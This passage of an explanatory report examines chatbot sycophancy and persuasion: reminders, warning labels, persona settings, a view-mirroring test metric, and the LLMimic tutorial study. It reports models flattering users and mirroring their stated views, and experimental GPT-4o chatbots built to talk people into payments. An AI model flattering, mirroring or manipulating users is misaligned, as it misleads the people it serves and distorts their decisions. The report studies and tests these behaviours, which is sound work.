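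Timed reminders can miss heavy use. A New Yorker who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night would see only the notice at the start. Reminders also reach many people who don't need them. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI estimated about 0.15% of its users send messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so a reminder to everyone would go to more than 600 other people for each user in that group. Most would lose only a second or two, but people soon learn to ignore messages that rarely apply to them. For someone in distress, a sudden notice that nobody is there could also feel like a rejection.

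A warning label could also easily make people reject an AI's good advice along with its bad advice. Written explanations had the opposite effect when Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict things such as whether a student would pass a course, with help from an AI. The explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a label improves people's decisions, because a drop in trust does not show that it does.

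### A steady persona or a chosen style

A company could also give its chatbot one steady style, or let users choose how it writes. Brandt and Wang's experiment suggests that a steady style need not make a chatbot less satisfying, but both versions matched users equally well on average. The experiment does not show that a steady chatbot has less influence.

The best argument for letting users choose a chatbot's style is that they then know why it sounds as it does. OpenAI's new approach to style gives up some of this advantage, because a user may never realise that a model has adapted to her if it infers her preferences from feedback and context. The company could keep most of the convenience by showing her what the model has inferred, as it wants its models to do when they compare job offers.

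Letting users choose how a chatbot talks is less useful against sycophancy, because they may choose a sycophantic style. Someone who asks for an encouraging tone might want only kinder wording but also get weaker criticism. A settings page could let users change the tone but not whether the chatbot points out mistakes.

A fixed style can also make an assistant harder to understand. A patient who writes in short, plain sentences may not follow an assistant that keeps using its usual medical vocabulary. OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6.2 Astra includes a sample instruction to stick with the user's terminology, and for editing it suggests telling the model to preserve the author's wording, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. A rule against repeating users' words would make the model worse at communicating with users and at editing, without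 doing much to protect anyone.

### Training and testing against sycophancy

Training can target a chatbot's tendency to agree with users without changing its vocabulary. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy are different model behaviours, which the company can train and test separately. That may be true of a carefully trained model, but the separation isn't automatic. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained to sound warmer also agreed with more false beliefs, while Shi and colleagues attributed much of the damage to the training data.

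OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update that addressed a related problem, poor responses in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standards in these conversations. This figure does not show whether users became less dependent or less distressed.

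Testing for view mirroring is fairly simple in principle. A journalist did it informally for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. He told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked if it agreed, and it replied, "I agree with part of that". In a new conversation, he said social media had made people lonelier, and the answer began, "Broadly, yes". ChatGPT may have shifted towards his stated view, or it may rate the second claim as better supported.

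A tester can separate these explanations by asking about the same claim each time and changing only the user's opinion:

view mirroring = share endorsing the claim when the user supports it − share endorsing it when the user opposes it

Suppose a model is tested on the claim that social media makes people lonelier. If it endorses the claim in 80% of conversations with supporters and 50% of those with opponents, its score is the difference, 30 percentage points. A model that always endorsed the claim would score zero, even though it would tell half of the users what they wanted to hear. The test needs many conversations because a chatbot's answer to the same question can vary. Testers also need to let the conversations continue, or they will miss models that change their answers only after repeated objections.

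A company that tests a chatbot only on simulated users may also misjudge its influence on people, who may be less compliant than models. The evidence comes from a different setting. In OpenAI's test of how well one model can persuade another to give it money, GPT-4o gave in to GPT-4.5 up to 57% of the time. When Fan and colleagues put people in a similar situation, with GPT-4o as the persuader, only 32.4% of those without special training agreed to pay. The payments were imaginary in both cases, and the comparison is rough because the persuaders were different models.

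The main drawback of this training is that a model may stop giving support that people deserve. This happened to most models in the *FIGS* tests when a prompt made them less sycophantic, so developers need to test for undeserved criticism as well as undeserved praise. Some people will also miss the old manner. In Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*, users mourned the "emotional resonance" of GPT-4o. A company can't dismiss all such complaints as dependence, since some people may have lost a chatbot that helped them.

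### Teaching people how models work

Fan and colleagues tried to protect people by teaching them how language models are trained. They built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which participants play a language model in training. Participants predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose between two replies to earn a reward. They learn from this how training on ratings can favour pleasing answers.

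The researchers randomly assigned American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and got usable data from 274 participants. Each person then used one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular reason, and one recommended hotels, including some marked as featured. The chatbots adapted their messages to people's demographic details. Participants knew they would not lose real money.

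People who had used LLMimic had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If the average effect applied to the chatbot that asked for money for no reason, the share of people paying would fall from 32.4% to about 22%. The result is barely significant (p = 0.045), and the confidence interval includes anything from a fall to 14% to hardly any change.

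It is less clear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI knowledge, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. LLMimic also contained material on persuasion, including manipulative messages and a demonstration of how models use emotional appeals and personalisation, and the history video was a poor control for this. People may have resisted because the tutorial had warned them about persuasion, in which case a short warning might work as well as a lesson on how models are trained. A third group that received only the warning would have helped settle this.

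None of the three chatbots was set up to mirror its users' style or views, so the trial is indirect evidence about rapport. Users who know why chatbots agree so readily might give that agreement less weight. But they might still feel comforted when a companion chatbot matches their mood, as people responded to ELIZA even though they knew it was a program.

The tutorial's main drawback is that it may make people resist good advice. Success rates were lower for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for children. People may still have been able to tell the requests apart. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the others did ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages come from small groups that were not randomly assigned, because they include only people the chatbot had persuaded. Fan and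 colleagues tested people immediately after the tutorial and say longer studies are needed to see whether the effect lasts.
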